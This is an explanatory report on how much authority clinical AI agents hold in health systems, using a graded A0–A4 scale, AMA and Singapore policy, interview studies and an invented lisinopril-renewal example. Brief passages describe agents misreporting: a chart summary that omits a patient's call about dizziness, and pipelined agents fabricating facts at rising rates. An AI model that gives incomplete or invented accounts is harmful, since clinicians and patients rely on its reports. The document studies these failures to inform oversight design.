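# Authorisation and delegation limits for clinical AI agents in health systems

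## What clinical AI agents do and how their authority is graded

Clinical AI agents are programs that use AI models to plan and carry out multi-step tasks in patient care, with tools such as the electronic health record. An agent can collect a patient's test results, prepare a prescription, message the patient and check a week later whether she replied. Hospitals have long had rules about which people may do such things, from professional licences to protocols that let nurses give flu vaccines without calling a doctor each time. Software holds no licence, so a health institution that installs an agent has to decide which acts it may perform, on whose authority and under what checks.

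Delegation means giving an agent permission to perform a defined act while a person or institution stays answerable for it. Few people object to an agent that books meeting rooms, but they disagree about consequential acts, meaning those that can change a patient's care, such as an order, a prescription, a triage decision or clinical advice. Some want a clinician to approve each consequential act before it takes effect. Others would delegate narrow tasks once the evidence is good enough, and a third group sees a place for AI that acts with no clinician in the decision. Judging between these positions requires a clear definition of an agent and a way to state how much authority it holds.

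### What makes software an agent

Most definitions describe a clinical AI agent by its components. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, list four: planning, which breaks a clinical goal into steps; action, which carries out the steps through tools and record systems; reflection, which evaluates the results and flags what is missing or doubtful; and memory, which keeps context from one step or visit to the next. In their example, an agent instructed to optimise one patient's anticoagulation (blood-thinning treatment) retrieves the guidelines, assesses the bleeding risk, checks for drug interactions and recommends a monitoring programme. This work used to need several separate systems or a person going between them.

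In a later review, Ardic (2026) treats memory as optional but still requires goal-directed planning, tool use and adapting actions to intermediate results. The review also removes human oversight from the definition, classing it as a deployment safeguard rather than a capability of the agent. Dinc and Ardic had earlier defined an agent as workflow support with limited autonomy and explicit clinical approval for high-impact decisions. The later definition is more useful here because it leaves open whether an agent should ever act without a clinician's approval.

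Hospitals also use many AI systems that are not agents. A risk score takes in data and returns a number, such as a patient's chance of a stroke within ten years. A chatbot returns text to whoever typed the question. A drafting tool turns one set of inputs into one document for a person to finish. An agent chooses its next step based on the last result, and it can act on other systems. If a referral letter needs a kidney test and the record has none, the drafting tool leaves a gap, while an agent could search an outside laboratory's records, find nothing and prepare a request for the test. Ordinary automation could not do this either. As *Agentic AI in Dermatology* points out, it runs fixed logic on structured inputs, whereas an agent built on a large language model can work through free text and situations for which nobody wrote a rule. *Agentic AI*, from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI),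 makes a similar distinction and excludes static predictive models, one-shot summaries and basic chatbots from its scope.

A product's name is a poor guide to how much authority it has. Oracle sells a "Clinical AI Agent" whose note-generation function is a drafting tool or close to one. It assembles a draft note from triage entries, examination findings and the conversation at the bedside, and a clinician reviews, edits and signs the draft. The function reached US emergency departments and inpatient wards in March (Oracle, 2026). In a press release, the company credits it with a 41% cut in documentation time in outpatient settings at AtlantiCare, a New Jersey health system.

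The research literature is nearly as loose. *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework*, a systematic review from November 2026, drew on 58 sources, of which only 12 evaluated systems with at least one agentic capability. Another 24 dealt with related technology such as chatbots, and 22 were legal, policy or ethical texts. Much of what people write about the risks of agents is therefore extrapolated from software that cannot act.

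### From proposal to effect

An invented example shows the difference between advising and acting. A health system with a dozen primary care clinics wants an agent to renew blood-pressure prescriptions. A 61-year-old patient has taken 10 mg of lisinopril a day for four years. She has nine tablets left and requests a refill through the online patient portal. Currently, the request goes to a clinician's inbox. The clinician checks her chart for recent blood pressure readings, kidney function and potassium, the last two of which lisinopril can disturb, and signs the renewal.

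A prescription renewal goes through the same stages whoever does the work. First, someone proposes it, for example renewing lisinopril 10 mg, 90 tablets. Then someone prepares it by entering the drug, dose, quantity and pharmacy as an order in the record system, ready to be signed. Release sends the signed order to the pharmacy. The effect comes days later, when the pharmacist has dispensed the tablets and the patient continues taking them. A mistake caught before release only needs correcting, but after release someone has to notice it and follow it up, possibly after the patient has taken the first tablet.

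*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* distinguishes drafting orders for a clinician's approval from placing an order, which it treats as a different level of agency, and ties the limits on an agent to how reversible and consequential the action is. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a chapter of an online handbook, gives hospital examples of actions that a human nominally supervises but does not individually approve, such as placing a message in a patient's portal, submitting a prior authorisation request to an insurer, or updating a medication list. According to the chapter, most academic medical centres built their AI governance for advisory systems, so their rules cover how to validate outputs but provide little control over what an agent does.

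Clinicians seem to distinguish between consulting a tool and handing over part of a workflow without being prompted. German physicians and nurses made this distinction in the interviews behind *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, although it was not in the interviewers' briefing. One physician expected agentic AI to organise the whole workflow in the background.

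But an agent that releases nothing can still determine the outcome. Two weeks before her refill request, the patient in the example rang the clinic to report dizziness on standing up, which can mean her blood pressure is now too low. A receptionist noted the call. The agent's summary lists three good readings and a normal potassium, but omits the call. Because of that omission, the clinician, who reads the summary but not the chart, signs and releases the order unchanged.

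An agent can exert this kind of influence at any stage before release. One that sorts the inbox can leave a request at the bottom until the patient runs out of tablets. One that fills in a year's supply as the default makes that the likely result, because accepting it is easier than changing it. The influence can also extend beyond the current case. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) notes that a single summary stored in the record may influence later clinicians or agents. If the summary that omits the dizziness goes into the chart, the next reader may take it for the full history.

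An institution needs to ask both what any agent can execute and what it can influence. The record system's access settings show fairly clearly what the agent can execute, but almost nothing about what it can influence.

### Where hospitals use agents in 2026

Most agents now used in health systems do office work. The trade publication Becker's Hospital Review reported the most detailed figures in February 2026, from Intermountain Health, a 33-hospital system based in Salt Lake City. One agent there triages every incoming IT ticket. It handled more than 150,000 in five months and saved an estimated 20,000 staff hours, or about eight minutes a ticket if both figures cover the same period. A human resources agent has resolved some 35,000 employee inquiries without anyone opening a case, which Intermountain estimates is the work of about 40 full-time positions. Other agents adjust job postings,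 compare clinical documentation with insurers' requirements and, in the call centre, cancel, reschedule and confirm appointments.

Executives at other health systems told the same publication why clinical use of agents lags behind administrative use. Northwestern Medicine, with 11 hospitals in and around Chicago, has had early success with agents in administration, documentation support and coding, where it can tolerate some error. Eric Shelley, its vice president of information services, said that in high-stakes clinical work "we're still in the first inning". Mass General Brigham had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. HonorHealth in Arizona had agents for follow-up after discharge and for testing before surgery, but had not expanded them beyond the departments that tried them.

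Surveys of the field are consistent with the executives' account. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026), an evidence map from July, found that early deployments were concentrated in administrative workflows and that clinical applications were expanding rapidly. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* describes the agents now in use as substantially human-supervised. Great Ormond Street Hospital, the London children's hospital, launched a programme in November 2026 to investigate how to integrate agents safely into hospital workflows, according to ICT&health's *NHS hospital explores the future of agentic AI* (2026).

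Several agents do work that falls between administration and clinical care. Financial Express' *AI is running hospitals now* describes the two agents that Clearmedi Healthcare, an Indian hospital chain, started with this year. One books appointments, which is clerical work. The other matches a patient's symptoms to a specialty, which is close to triage, because a patient with chest pain who is sent to gastroenterology loses time she may need. *Agentic AI in Dermatology* reports that, in the United States, Duke Health intends to use agents in cardiology for scheduling, resource allocation and connecting patients with clinical trials, and that agents at Ochsner Health continuously review primary care clinicians' patient lists. Hippocratic AI (2026), which sells voice agents that talk to patients, claims more than 250 million patient interactions and offers services for chronic care and medication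 adherence. That figure is the vendor's own and does not show what the agents advised or whether the advice was good.

Clerical acts can have clinical effects too. Liu and Liu describe an imagined patient on warfarin, a blood thinner that requires regular blood tests, who is travelling when a test falls due. Under a protocol that clinicians approved, an agent postpones the test for a short time, reports that the last result was in range and closes the outreach task. Each step is defensible on its own. But if closing the task removed the only reminder, nobody is tracking a test that is still due. A hospital that exempted "administrative" agents from scrutiny would miss this problem.

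The clearest case of an agent-like system with real clinical authority is UpDoc, whose role is narrow. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared it in 2025 to give insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. Clinicians set the targets and limits, and the system may withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help, as the physician Rajiva Gupta explains in the Hindustan Times article *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*.

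The general-purpose products stop well short of that. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) announced a link to Epic, one of the main health record systems, on 1 September. OpenAI's help page says that clinicians make the final decisions and that the access is read-only, so the software can read a chart through the link but cannot place an order in it.

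### The gradient from A0 to A4

The terms "autonomous" and "supervised" are too coarse to describe these differences. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels. At A0 (informational support), the agent supplies information. At A1 (advisory decision support), it recommends. At A2 (human-confirmed execution), it prepares an action that the hospital's systems could carry out, and a human authorises it before release. At A3 (bounded delegated action), it executes actions within limits, without human approval of the particular case. At A4 (adaptive autonomous management), its authority extends to managing care as circumstances change. The choice of level depends mainly on whether the agent has authority to execute and whether a human authorises each case.

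The paper calls the step from A1 to A2 the action-enablement boundary. Below it, the agent produces only text. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025), a survey with its own scale, notes that this preserves clinical authority but forces clinicians to turn the text into orders themselves. Typing "10 mg" makes a clinician think briefly about the dose, whereas clicking on a filled-in order does not. Once an executable order exists, the approval step has to prompt that thought instead, which is presumably why Liu and Liu require approval to be explicit, informed and case-specific. Taken literally, this requirement rules out sending an order because nobody objected within 24 hours, since nobody explicitly approved it. If a clinician signs forty orders with one click, it is doubtful that the approval was informed for each one.

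The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3. Beyond it, the agent may act without a person authorising each case at the time. Instead, people at the institution have given a standing authorisation for a class of acts, such as renewals of a certain kind. The clinician who would otherwise have seen a patient's request may see it only in a later audit, or never. Unlike an error in a single approval, which affects one patient, an error in a standing authorisation affects every patient who meets its criteria until someone finds it.

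Liu and Liu grade each task-action pair within its deployment workflow, not the product as a whole. In OpenAI's healthcare service, for example, summarising a patient's information is A0 and reasoning through possible diagnoses for a particular patient is A1, though both happen in the same window. A single grade for the product would be too high for the first use or too low for the second.

An agent's grade should account for its workflow, because identical software can hold different authority in two clinics if one has a nurse check each renewal and the other issues renewals unchecked. *ClinGuard* (2026), a governance framework for agents that coordinate care, is more granular and would grant autonomy separately for each combination of task type, care pathway version and hospital unit. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* likewise sorts actions, rather than systems, into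 those an agent may execute automatically, those a clinician must confirm and those that require escalating the case to a human. Such detailed grading adds administrative work, since a busy agent might need dozens of grades and somebody has to keep them current.

Liu and Liu also describe a configuration with three descriptors that do not set its level: decision influence, temporal reach and scope adaptability. Decision influence appears to mean how strongly the agent's output shapes what a human decides. Two advisory agents can differ in decision influence and still both be at A1, for example if one puts its recommendation in a side panel and the other puts it in a box that the clinician must dismiss before opening the chart.

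Temporal reach is how far ahead the agent's work extends. A 30-day renewal and a one-year renewal can both be A3, but the longer one leaves more time for a patient's kidney function to worsen unobserved. In their paper on long-horizon agents, Liu and Liu offer a related measure called action depth, which is the number of consequential actions an agent has taken since a clinician last reassessed the case. An agent that renews a 90-day supply four times between annual visits reaches a depth of four.

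Scope adaptability is how far an agent can change the range of what it does. An agent confined to a fixed list of drugs has little, while one that is allowed to substitute a related drug when the first is out of stock has more. Whoever wrote the limits may not have considered the substitute.

Other scales divide the range of autonomy at different points, so the same number can mean different things. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) has three levels: assisted, cooperative and fully autonomous. At the second level, a clinician reviews outputs before clinical action, and at the third, the agent runs whole workflows with minimal oversight. An agent that renews one class of prescription within tight limits fits neither level well. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* runs from L0 to L5, with delegated execution starting at L3. The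 2025 survey uses L2 for decision support, which is A1 here. In *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, tier 0 covers tasks that a physician may not delegate. A contract for "level 2 autonomy" is therefore ambiguous unless it names the scale.

The five-level gradient has an advantage over the three-level one for institutions that must write rules, because it separates a prepared order from a recommendation and a bounded permission from a general one. Disagreements about delegation are about these two distinctions.

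### Four versions of the renewal agent

The health system in the example could buy its renewal agent in any of four forms, with the request, the patient and the drug the same in each.

| What the agent does with the request | What a clinician does before release | Who releases the order | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises the chart | Decides, then writes and signs the order | Clinician | A0 |
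| Recommends renewal at the same dose | Weighs the advice, then writes and signs the order | Clinician | A1 |
| Prepares the order and holds it | Reviews this patient's order and approves it | Clinician, by approving | A2 |
| Renews when the request meets written limits | Nothing, unless the agent escalates | Agent, under a standing authorisation | A3 |

In the first version, the agent reports the last three blood pressures, the latest potassium and kidney results, and the date of the last visit, without offering an opinion. In the second, it also recommends renewing the prescription at the same dose for 90 days. The clinician still has to create the order, so the agent remains on the advisory side of the action-enablement boundary. If clinicians followed its advice every time, it would have high decision influence but remain at A1.

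In the third version, the agent puts a complete order in the clinician's queue. The pharmacy receives nothing until the clinician has seen the relevant facts and approved this woman's renewal specifically. In the fourth version, the agent checks the request against the institution's limits, which might require an unchanged drug and dose and recent blood pressure, kidney and potassium results within set ranges. If the request meets every limit, the agent sends the order to the pharmacy. Otherwise, it stops and hands the request to a named member of staff.

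None of these is at level A4. An A4 agent might raise the dose when readings drift upward, order the follow-up blood test and revise the plan again in the spring.

The fourth version also shows why one agent needs several grades. Sending the renewal is A3, but if the agent finds that the potassium result is out of date and prepares a test request for a clinician to sign, that is A2. Telling the patient that her tablets are on the way has its own grade, and the exchange becomes more delicate once the agent starts answering her reply about dizziness. Refusing a renewal also needs thought, because a patient who gets no renewal and no human contact may stop taking her medicine.

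Patients may not see a prescription renewal as clinical. TechTarget's *What do patients think of AI in patient portal messages?* reports on a survey of 1,185 patients that grouped prescription refills with appointment scheduling as logistical questions. For these questions, 57.4% of respondents preferred a faster AI-generated response, while for medical questions such as a new symptom, 63.1% would wait for a healthcare professional. However, the survey asked about messages, and replying to a question about a refill requires less authority than issuing one. The woman in the example has sent what looks like a logistical request, but her chart records a phone call about dizziness, which makes it a medical question as well.

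### What a grade leaves open

An agent's level describes its authority, but not how often it is right or how much harm its errors cause. An A0 chart summary that omits a drug allergy could do more harm than a year of A3 renewals within narrow limits. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* compares two tools at the same level of autonomy, one that produces an internal administrative summary and one that explains consent to people joining a trial, and concludes that oversight should depend on both autonomy and impact. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, on robots in clinical care, cautions that a single label can conceal differences and proposes separate reporting of the machine's abilities, the AI's recommendations, the workflow's progress and the human's authority.

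Liu and Liu state in their viewpoint article that applying the gradient to real and hypothetical systems illustrates the reasoning but does not establish reliability or the safety of delegated action. They place the evidence in a separate document, an autonomy safety case, and the permissions in an automation scope of practice. They also call greater autonomy optional and say that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a task. Nothing in the definitions implies that A4 is the mature form of the technology, although people may infer this from the numbering.

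It is not yet known whether two people would give the same agent the same grade. Liu and Liu list agreement on classification among the matters that independent evaluation must still assess, along with feasibility, the burden of implementation and the effects on care. Easy cases will probably cause no trouble, but the renewal agent raises some harder ones. If a recommendation comes with an "accept" button that writes the order, one rater may classify it as advice (A1) and another as a prepared action (A2). A clinician might also tell the agent to keep renewing a patient's prescription until her visit in June. That instruction is specific to the patient, but by the second renewal it is no longer contemporaneous. The wording of the delegation boundary therefore seems to place it in A3, even though clinicians have always written prescriptions with repeats. A hospital that uses "A2" in a policy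 would do well to specify who approves what, and when.

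## The case for a clinician approving every consequential act

The most cautious of the three positions limits an agent's authority over consequential acts to A2. Agents may inform, recommend and prepare, but a clinician must authorise each act for each patient before it takes effect. Supporters of this position would accept the first three versions of the renewal agent but reject the fourth, which sends the order to the pharmacy under a standing authorisation.

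Some physicians would oppose independent AI prescribers however accurate they became. Leanna Knight, a delegate for residents and fellows at the American Medical Association (AMA), told its annual meeting in June 2026 that AI may one day be more efficient than doctors. She still opposed independent AI prescribers, arguing that efficiency does not replace the humanity of being someone's doctor. LaTasha Seliby Perkins, speaking for the American Academy of Family Physicians, said AI's current shortcomings make it inadvisable to use AI to support clinical decisions unless a physician verifies the output. Better evidence might change Seliby Perkins's position, but probably not Knight's. Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026), a repost of a MedPage Today report, covers both speeches.

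### What the AMA has adopted

At that meeting, the AMA's House of Delegates directed the association to campaign for laws on AI that works autonomously or semiautonomously in diagnosis, prescribing, care management or other functions. According to Henry (2026), in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, such tools would have to fit into a physician-led care team, and a clinician could use them only "at the direction of the treating physician". They would also have to respect continuity of care, come with auditable data on safety and efficacy, and comply with relevant regulations. In a press release, the AMA describes AI as an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker, and also demands physician review of insurers' coverage decisions. These positions commit the AMA to lobbying, but hospitals do not have to follow them.

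The resolution began in Texas, where the state's medical association had adopted its own policy against AI as an independent diagnostic or prescriptive tool, or as a substitute for a physician in managing care, and asked its AMA delegates to seek something similar nationally (Pierce, *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*). In *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, a proposal to the AMA's private practice section, Tyroch (2026) asked for similar model legislation and a bar on licensing AI "providers". The House adopted a softer text that sets conditions for autonomous tools, which the Texas policy opposes, and orders a study of licensure.

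The AMA's *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor* describes a "clear line" between AI as a tool and the practice of medicine. The line is less clear in the June wording, because a physician directs an agent both when she tells it to renew one patient's lisinopril today and when she tells it to renew lisinopril for all her stable patients until further notice. The first instruction is case-specific authorisation, while the second is closer to standing authorisation, which would put the agent at A3.

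Standing AMA policy, which Tyroch reprints, is stricter in places. AI may not generate records, communications or other content on a physician's behalf without that physician's "consent and final review". If a prepared order counts as such content, the policy requires A2. For medical decisions in general, the rule is that "with few exceptions" a qualified human should be in the loop and able to intervene or override. This is weaker than requiring approval, because a physician who has an hour to cancel each renewal is able to override the agent even if they never look at a case.

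The same policy defines a qualified human as a licensed physician who could provide the service without AI. A nurse practitioner or pharmacist would not count, so the AMA's rule is narrower than one that allows any clinician to approve. Under the policy, the greater the potential harm, the earlier in the care plan a physician should apply judgement. A check at the end might be enough for a routine renewal of blood-pressure medication, but a physician might have to settle the dose of a blood thinner before the agent prepares anything.

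In August the AMA added a more general statement of what doctors are for, written with the Digital Medicine Society. AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) lists five responsibilities that it expects to outlast any change in technology:

- preserving trust through human connection, which includes empathy and shared decision-making
- demonstrating and promoting clinical judgement
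- leading the evolution of medical practice
- stewarding the responsible use of technology
- advancing the profession, which includes training physicians who keep their own clinical expertise.

Clinical judgement is the item most relevant to approval. Under the framework, AI can generate information and find patterns, while physicians remain responsible for balancing competing risks and making decisions that fit a patient's circumstances, preferences and goals. But the framework does not specify any act, such as a prescription, that a physician must approve. It describes a future in which other professionals, patients and technology take on some clinical work, and physicians have a central role in deciding which responsibilities they keep. A health system could cite the framework to support either A2 for every renewal or an A3 protocol that its own physicians designed.

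John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, put it more bluntly when the framework came out: "Physicians have to be in the loop," he said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*. By October the association had published guidance on agentic AI under which clinical authority "should be earned through evidence", as Kallur quotes it in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. That principle is more compatible with delegating bounded tasks than with requiring a clinician to approve every consequential act.

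### Reasons for approving each act

Whyte supports physician oversight mainly on the ground that patients deserve decisions guided by someone who understands their individual needs. The clinician in the renewal example may know that her patient lives alone and fell on the stairs last winter. Neither fact affects the potassium result, but together they make a little dizziness matter more. An agent could read some of this in the record, but the rest is in the clinician's memory or comes out only when somebody asks. The argument is strongest where the approver knows the patient. In a clinic that pools its refill requests, the approver may never have met the patient and may see only the chart that the agent has already read.

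In the June debate, Avani Patel, a physician from Mississippi, also relayed another delegate's story of a simpler failure, in which an AI program reported an HbA1c of 11.2 and diagnosed diabetes. HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over about three months, and 11.2% would mean badly controlled diabetes. The number was actually the patient's haemoglobin, for which 11.2 is only slightly low. A physician who saw both results would probably have caught the mistake, but so might a simple rule that checks which test a number came from. The story is second-hand, and it supports checking results more than it supports having a physician do every check.

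Mistakes do less harm when they are caught early. If an agent adds a false diagnosis of diabetes to a patient's problem list, the next clinician or agent could start a diabetes drug because of it. In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, an interview study led from Stanford University (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026), the head of a healthcare AI startup said that if AI wrote patient histories straight into permanent records without oversight, then over enough patients the mistakes would severely affect lives. The study also cites an experiment in which agents that rarely invented facts on their own did so at rates approaching 14% once researchers joined them in a pipeline, because errors by earlier agents led later ones to fabricate. A clinician's approval can stop an error from spreading this way, provided it comes before the error enters the record and the clinician checks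 something other than the agent's own account.

Professional duty is a separate reason for requiring approval, and it would still apply if the error rate fell. A biomedical engineering professor in the same study observed that surgeons may not trust a tool because they are "on the hook" for what happens. If the clinician is accountable for the renewal, it seems fair that she should be able to stop it. An institution could respond to this argument by taking on that accountability, which is what a standing authorisation tries to arrange. Defenders of case-by-case approval would reply that, as the AMA framework puts it, patients rely on physicians for an accountability that technology alone cannot provide, and that a hospital committee is a poor substitute. Approval also has to include the freedom to refuse. In November the AMA resolved to seek legal protection for physicians who decline an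 AI tool's recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*.

Another argument for clinician approval is that it preserves trust. Philip Bernard, who chairs the Texas Medical Association's committee on health information technology, predicted that autonomous agents with no human in the loop would eventually break down the patient-physician relationship. Whyte's newspaper article about Utah's pilot of autonomous prescribing centred on trust, which he called the foundation of medicine. Public opinion gives this argument some support: KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) mentions new polling that suggests more adults are open to health AI if a human conducts a final review. The polling indicates what patients will accept, but not whether it protects them. One physician in the Stanford-led study noted that users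 can be led to trust something that does not deserve it. A clinician's approval would create such misplaced trust if the clinician did not take responsibility for the decision.

### Judgement and execution in Singapore

Singapore's government, which wants to use agents widely, has reached a related view. Staff in its public health system have created more than 12,000 of them on a shared platform called AgentSea, according to Tan (2026), in *Speech by Mr Tan Kiat How, Senior Minister of State*. The one Tan described prepares patient summaries before consultations, which is A0 work. He argued that the risk changes once AI acts. A professional can review a drafted note before anything happens, but with an agent, people must decide in advance what authority it has, what it may never do and which decisions must remain human. They must also be able to reconstruct what it did and stop it quickly.

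The Ministry of Health updated its Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Guidelines (AIHGle 2.0) this year. In Tan's summary, developers should develop responsibly, institutions should deploy safely and professionals should use AI wisely. This includes evaluating safety and performance, setting up multidisciplinary governance, monitoring systems after deployment and keeping a process for reporting incidents. Professional judgement is to remain with people. Tan added that safeguards around an agent's actions must strengthen as its agency grows.

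Keeping judgement with people is a looser requirement than having them approve every act. Tan imagined an agent looking after an elderly patient just out of hospital. It checks that her appointments are booked, reminds her about her medicines, flags a missed test and escalates to the care team when the case calls for clinical judgement. The doctor remains responsible for the clinical decision, but nobody approves each reminder. Singapore's health minister, Ong Ye Kung, similarly told parliament in March that a risk assessment tool in the national screening programme would be "AI-enhanced, not AI-decided" (reported in Galvez, 2026, *Singapore to roll out AI health screening under 'AI-enhanced' framework*).

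Much therefore depends on whether renewing a prescription is judgement or execution. On one view, the doctor made the decision four years ago and each renewal merely carries it out. Seliby Perkins rejected that view at the AMA meeting. She said that refills for hypertension, diabetes, depression, anticoagulation and controlled substances are "not merely administrative transactions". A renewal also gives somebody a chance to notice that a drug no longer suits the patient, as the woman's phone call about dizziness suggests. If each renewal is a new decision, even Singapore's looser formula would seem to keep the agent at A2.

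### What people who work with agents report

Aránguiz Dias and her co-authors studied how people in healthcare understand and evaluate agents. Between August and December 2025, they interviewed 20 people in the United States by video for 45 to 60 minutes each. Some developed AI systems, and others fitted them into clinical workflows or used them in care. The group included a startup chief executive, two professors, several doctoral students and one nurse practitioner. The researchers chose some participants for their roles and found others through referrals. They used grounded theory, deriving categories from the transcripts instead of testing a hypothesis fixed beforehand, and two coders independently coded a subset of the interviews.

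Nearly every participant in the study said that current systems need continuing human oversight, especially in diagnosis and other high-stakes decisions. One called the systems "0% autonomous", and another knew of none that would make a clinical judgement by itself. The study concludes that healthcare agents operate under near-total human oversight, even though vendors advertise autonomous clinical reasoning.

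One reason participants gave is that liability stays with clinicians. The startup executive thought society has no framework for letting something that is sometimes wrong act in a high-stakes setting. Clinicians also want the same answer every time, which these systems do not give. A professor of medicine described asking which clinical trials a patient was eligible for and getting four on some runs and none on others. He also said the field does not yet know which metrics matter. Without agreed measures, the startup executive's company relies on a small group of physicians to test each release, so human judgement is both the evaluation and the safeguard.

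Interviews like these are useful for learning what informed people worry about and how they explain their caution. But a sample of twenty people, some of whom recommended one another, is not enough to establish how much authority agents hold across US hospitals. The interviews also cannot establish that the oversight participants described catches errors, because the researchers did not watch them work. The authors acknowledge that the sample leaned towards technical people at universities, technology companies and research institutions, with few frontline clinicians and little input from patients, administrators or regulators.

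The study's account of current practice was also incomplete, or soon became so. UpDoc, the insulin-dosing system, received its clearance in 2025, and Tyroch's proposal notes that the company Doctronic has gained authority under a Utah pilot to renew prescriptions independently. Describing current practice also does not justify keeping it. The study attributes the limits on agents to accountability and liability as much as to technical weakness, so someone who favours delegation could accept all its findings and conclude that the liability rules need changing.

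### Objections and replies

The strongest objection to this position is that clinicians who must approve every consequential act may stop checking each one carefully. One doctoral student in the Stanford-led study thought that verifying AI output was probably a bigger bottleneck than generating it, and people tend to find ways round bottlenecks. An opinion piece in the medical journal JAMA, which Axios reported alongside the AMA framework, goes further and argues that keeping humans in the loop may lead to worse outcomes.

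The AMA's answer is to give reviewers better information. Its June policies call for decision-support tools that give physicians enough information to judge a recommendation, which may include its data sources and a grading of the evidence. The August framework adds that physicians must preserve the independent expertise that oversight depends on. For the renewal agent, this would mean an approval screen that shows the clinician the blood pressure readings and every contact since the last visit, including the receptionist's note about dizziness, alongside the agent's summary. That seems a sensible design, though it assumes that she reads the screen. Whyte replied to the JAMA piece by asking whether performing a diagnostic test is really the practice of medicine, which he called an art. His question doesn't address the claim about outcomes. Experiments on how often clinicians catch an agent's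 errors are a better guide than either assertion.

Critics also argue that where clinicians are scarce, requiring one to approve each act may make patients wait or go without care. At the AMA meeting, Knight raised the opposite concern, that health systems might deploy AI disproportionately in underserved communities, so that vulnerable patients get "algorithmic care" while others see a physician. Tyroch's proposal accepts a supporting role for AI in such places, where it can help rural primary care physicians analyse data and offer care closer to that of urban centres. These replies are persuasive where there is a physician to support, but they do little for a patient who would run out of medication without an automated renewal. The AMA's insistence on a licensed physician also makes the shortage worse than it would be if a nurse practitioner or pharmacist could approve.

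The last objection is that approving each act loses much of the time automation was supposed to save. Tan proposes automating execution and putting the time saved into human judgement, the part people do best. The biomedical engineering professor told the interviewers that an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators, the implants that treat some movement disorders, cut clinicians' time from fifteen minutes per patient to five. The clinician still reviews the settings before they take effect. This is one person's report, but it suggests that an A2 agent can save most of the clinician's time when preparation was most of the work.

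Renewals are less favourable because there is less preparation to remove. Suppose the dozen clinics receive 200 requests a day and a clinician now spends two minutes on each, or nearly seven hours in all. If the agent gathers the results and fills in the order, the clinician needs perhaps thirty seconds to judge each request, or an hour and forty minutes a day. On these invented figures, A2 keeps three-quarters of the time A3 would save, and refusing A3 takes up the other hundred minutes. A health system might well think that a good use of time, since a clinician looks at 200 patients' treatment each day. But a busy clinic will be tempted to cut the thirty seconds to ten, which is too little time to find the phone call about dizziness.

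## The case for delegating bounded tasks once evidence supports it

Under a second position, an agent could reach A3 one narrow task at a time, after building a record under supervision. The renewal agent would begin by preparing orders for clinicians to sign. If they rarely had reason to change its orders for, say, lisinopril at the same dose in adults with recent normal blood tests, the institution could issue a standing authorisation for those renewals and keep the rest at A2. If audit results were poor, the institution would return those renewals to A2.

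Supporters of delegation can accept most of the reasons for requiring clinician approval. They may agree that a renewal involves judgement and that an agent will sometimes miss something a doctor would have noticed. But they think these misses can be measured, and they expect that on a narrow enough task the number can fall to a level the institution already tolerates from its staff. This would not satisfy Knight, but it would answer the objection to today's error rates, provided someone collects the evidence.

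### The AMA's four questions

The AMA's non-binding framework for agentic AI, published on 13 October 2026, comes close to this position. According to Kallur's summary, clinicians following it work through four questions before and after they adopt an agent.

They start with the agent's function, which covers what it does, for which patients and in which setting. For the dozen clinics, "Renews lisinopril at an unchanged dose for adults already treated in our primary care clinics" is specific enough to test, because the evaluators can work out from it which requests to collect. "Renews blood-pressure prescriptions" would be too loose.

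Clinicians should next examine the evidence on the agent's performance, safety, clinical benefit and fit with the patient population, and how uncertain that evidence is. They should examine it more closely where failure would do more harm. An agent can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. For example, it might agree with doctors on nearly every prescription renewal without improving patients' blood pressure. It might also do well with 50-year-olds but badly with 80-year-olds whose kidneys are failing.

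The next question, authority and oversight, covers what the agent may do, under what conditions, and who monitors it. The AMA allows for "human or institutional oversight", in Kallur's wording. A committee that audits a sample of renewals each month is institutional oversight, so the framework seems to leave room for A3. The AMA's standing policy leaves much less room because it requires a physician's final review of AI-generated content.

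Accountability comes last, and the AMA would divide it according to who had the authority, control and knowledge to prevent harm.

The AMA wants clinicians to reassess evidence, risk, authority and oversight often, because evidence, performance, risk and the technology all change, and authority should change with them. If the laboratory's link to the record system develops a fault and potassium results start arriving two days late, renewing lisinopril without a clinician becomes riskier, even though the agent is the same program. If the supplier replaces the underlying AI model, the clinics' year of good results comes from a product they no longer run. The function changes only when somebody decides to change it, and the whole process should then start again.

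Kallur's summary gives no figures for the agreement rate that would justify A3 or for the interval between reviews. Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told the Los Angeles Times in October that AI tools practising medicine on their own would have to meet very high standards, and said, "I don't think they can meet that burden" (HealthDay, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State*, 2026). A health system could follow the framework and stay at A2 for years.

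### Retinal screening since 2018

American primary care has had a system with bounded authority since April 2018, when the FDA authorised IDx-DR to screen for diabetic retinopathy. This is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Clinic staff photograph both eyes, and if the pictures are good enough, the software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in twelve months. No clinician has to interpret the photographs first.

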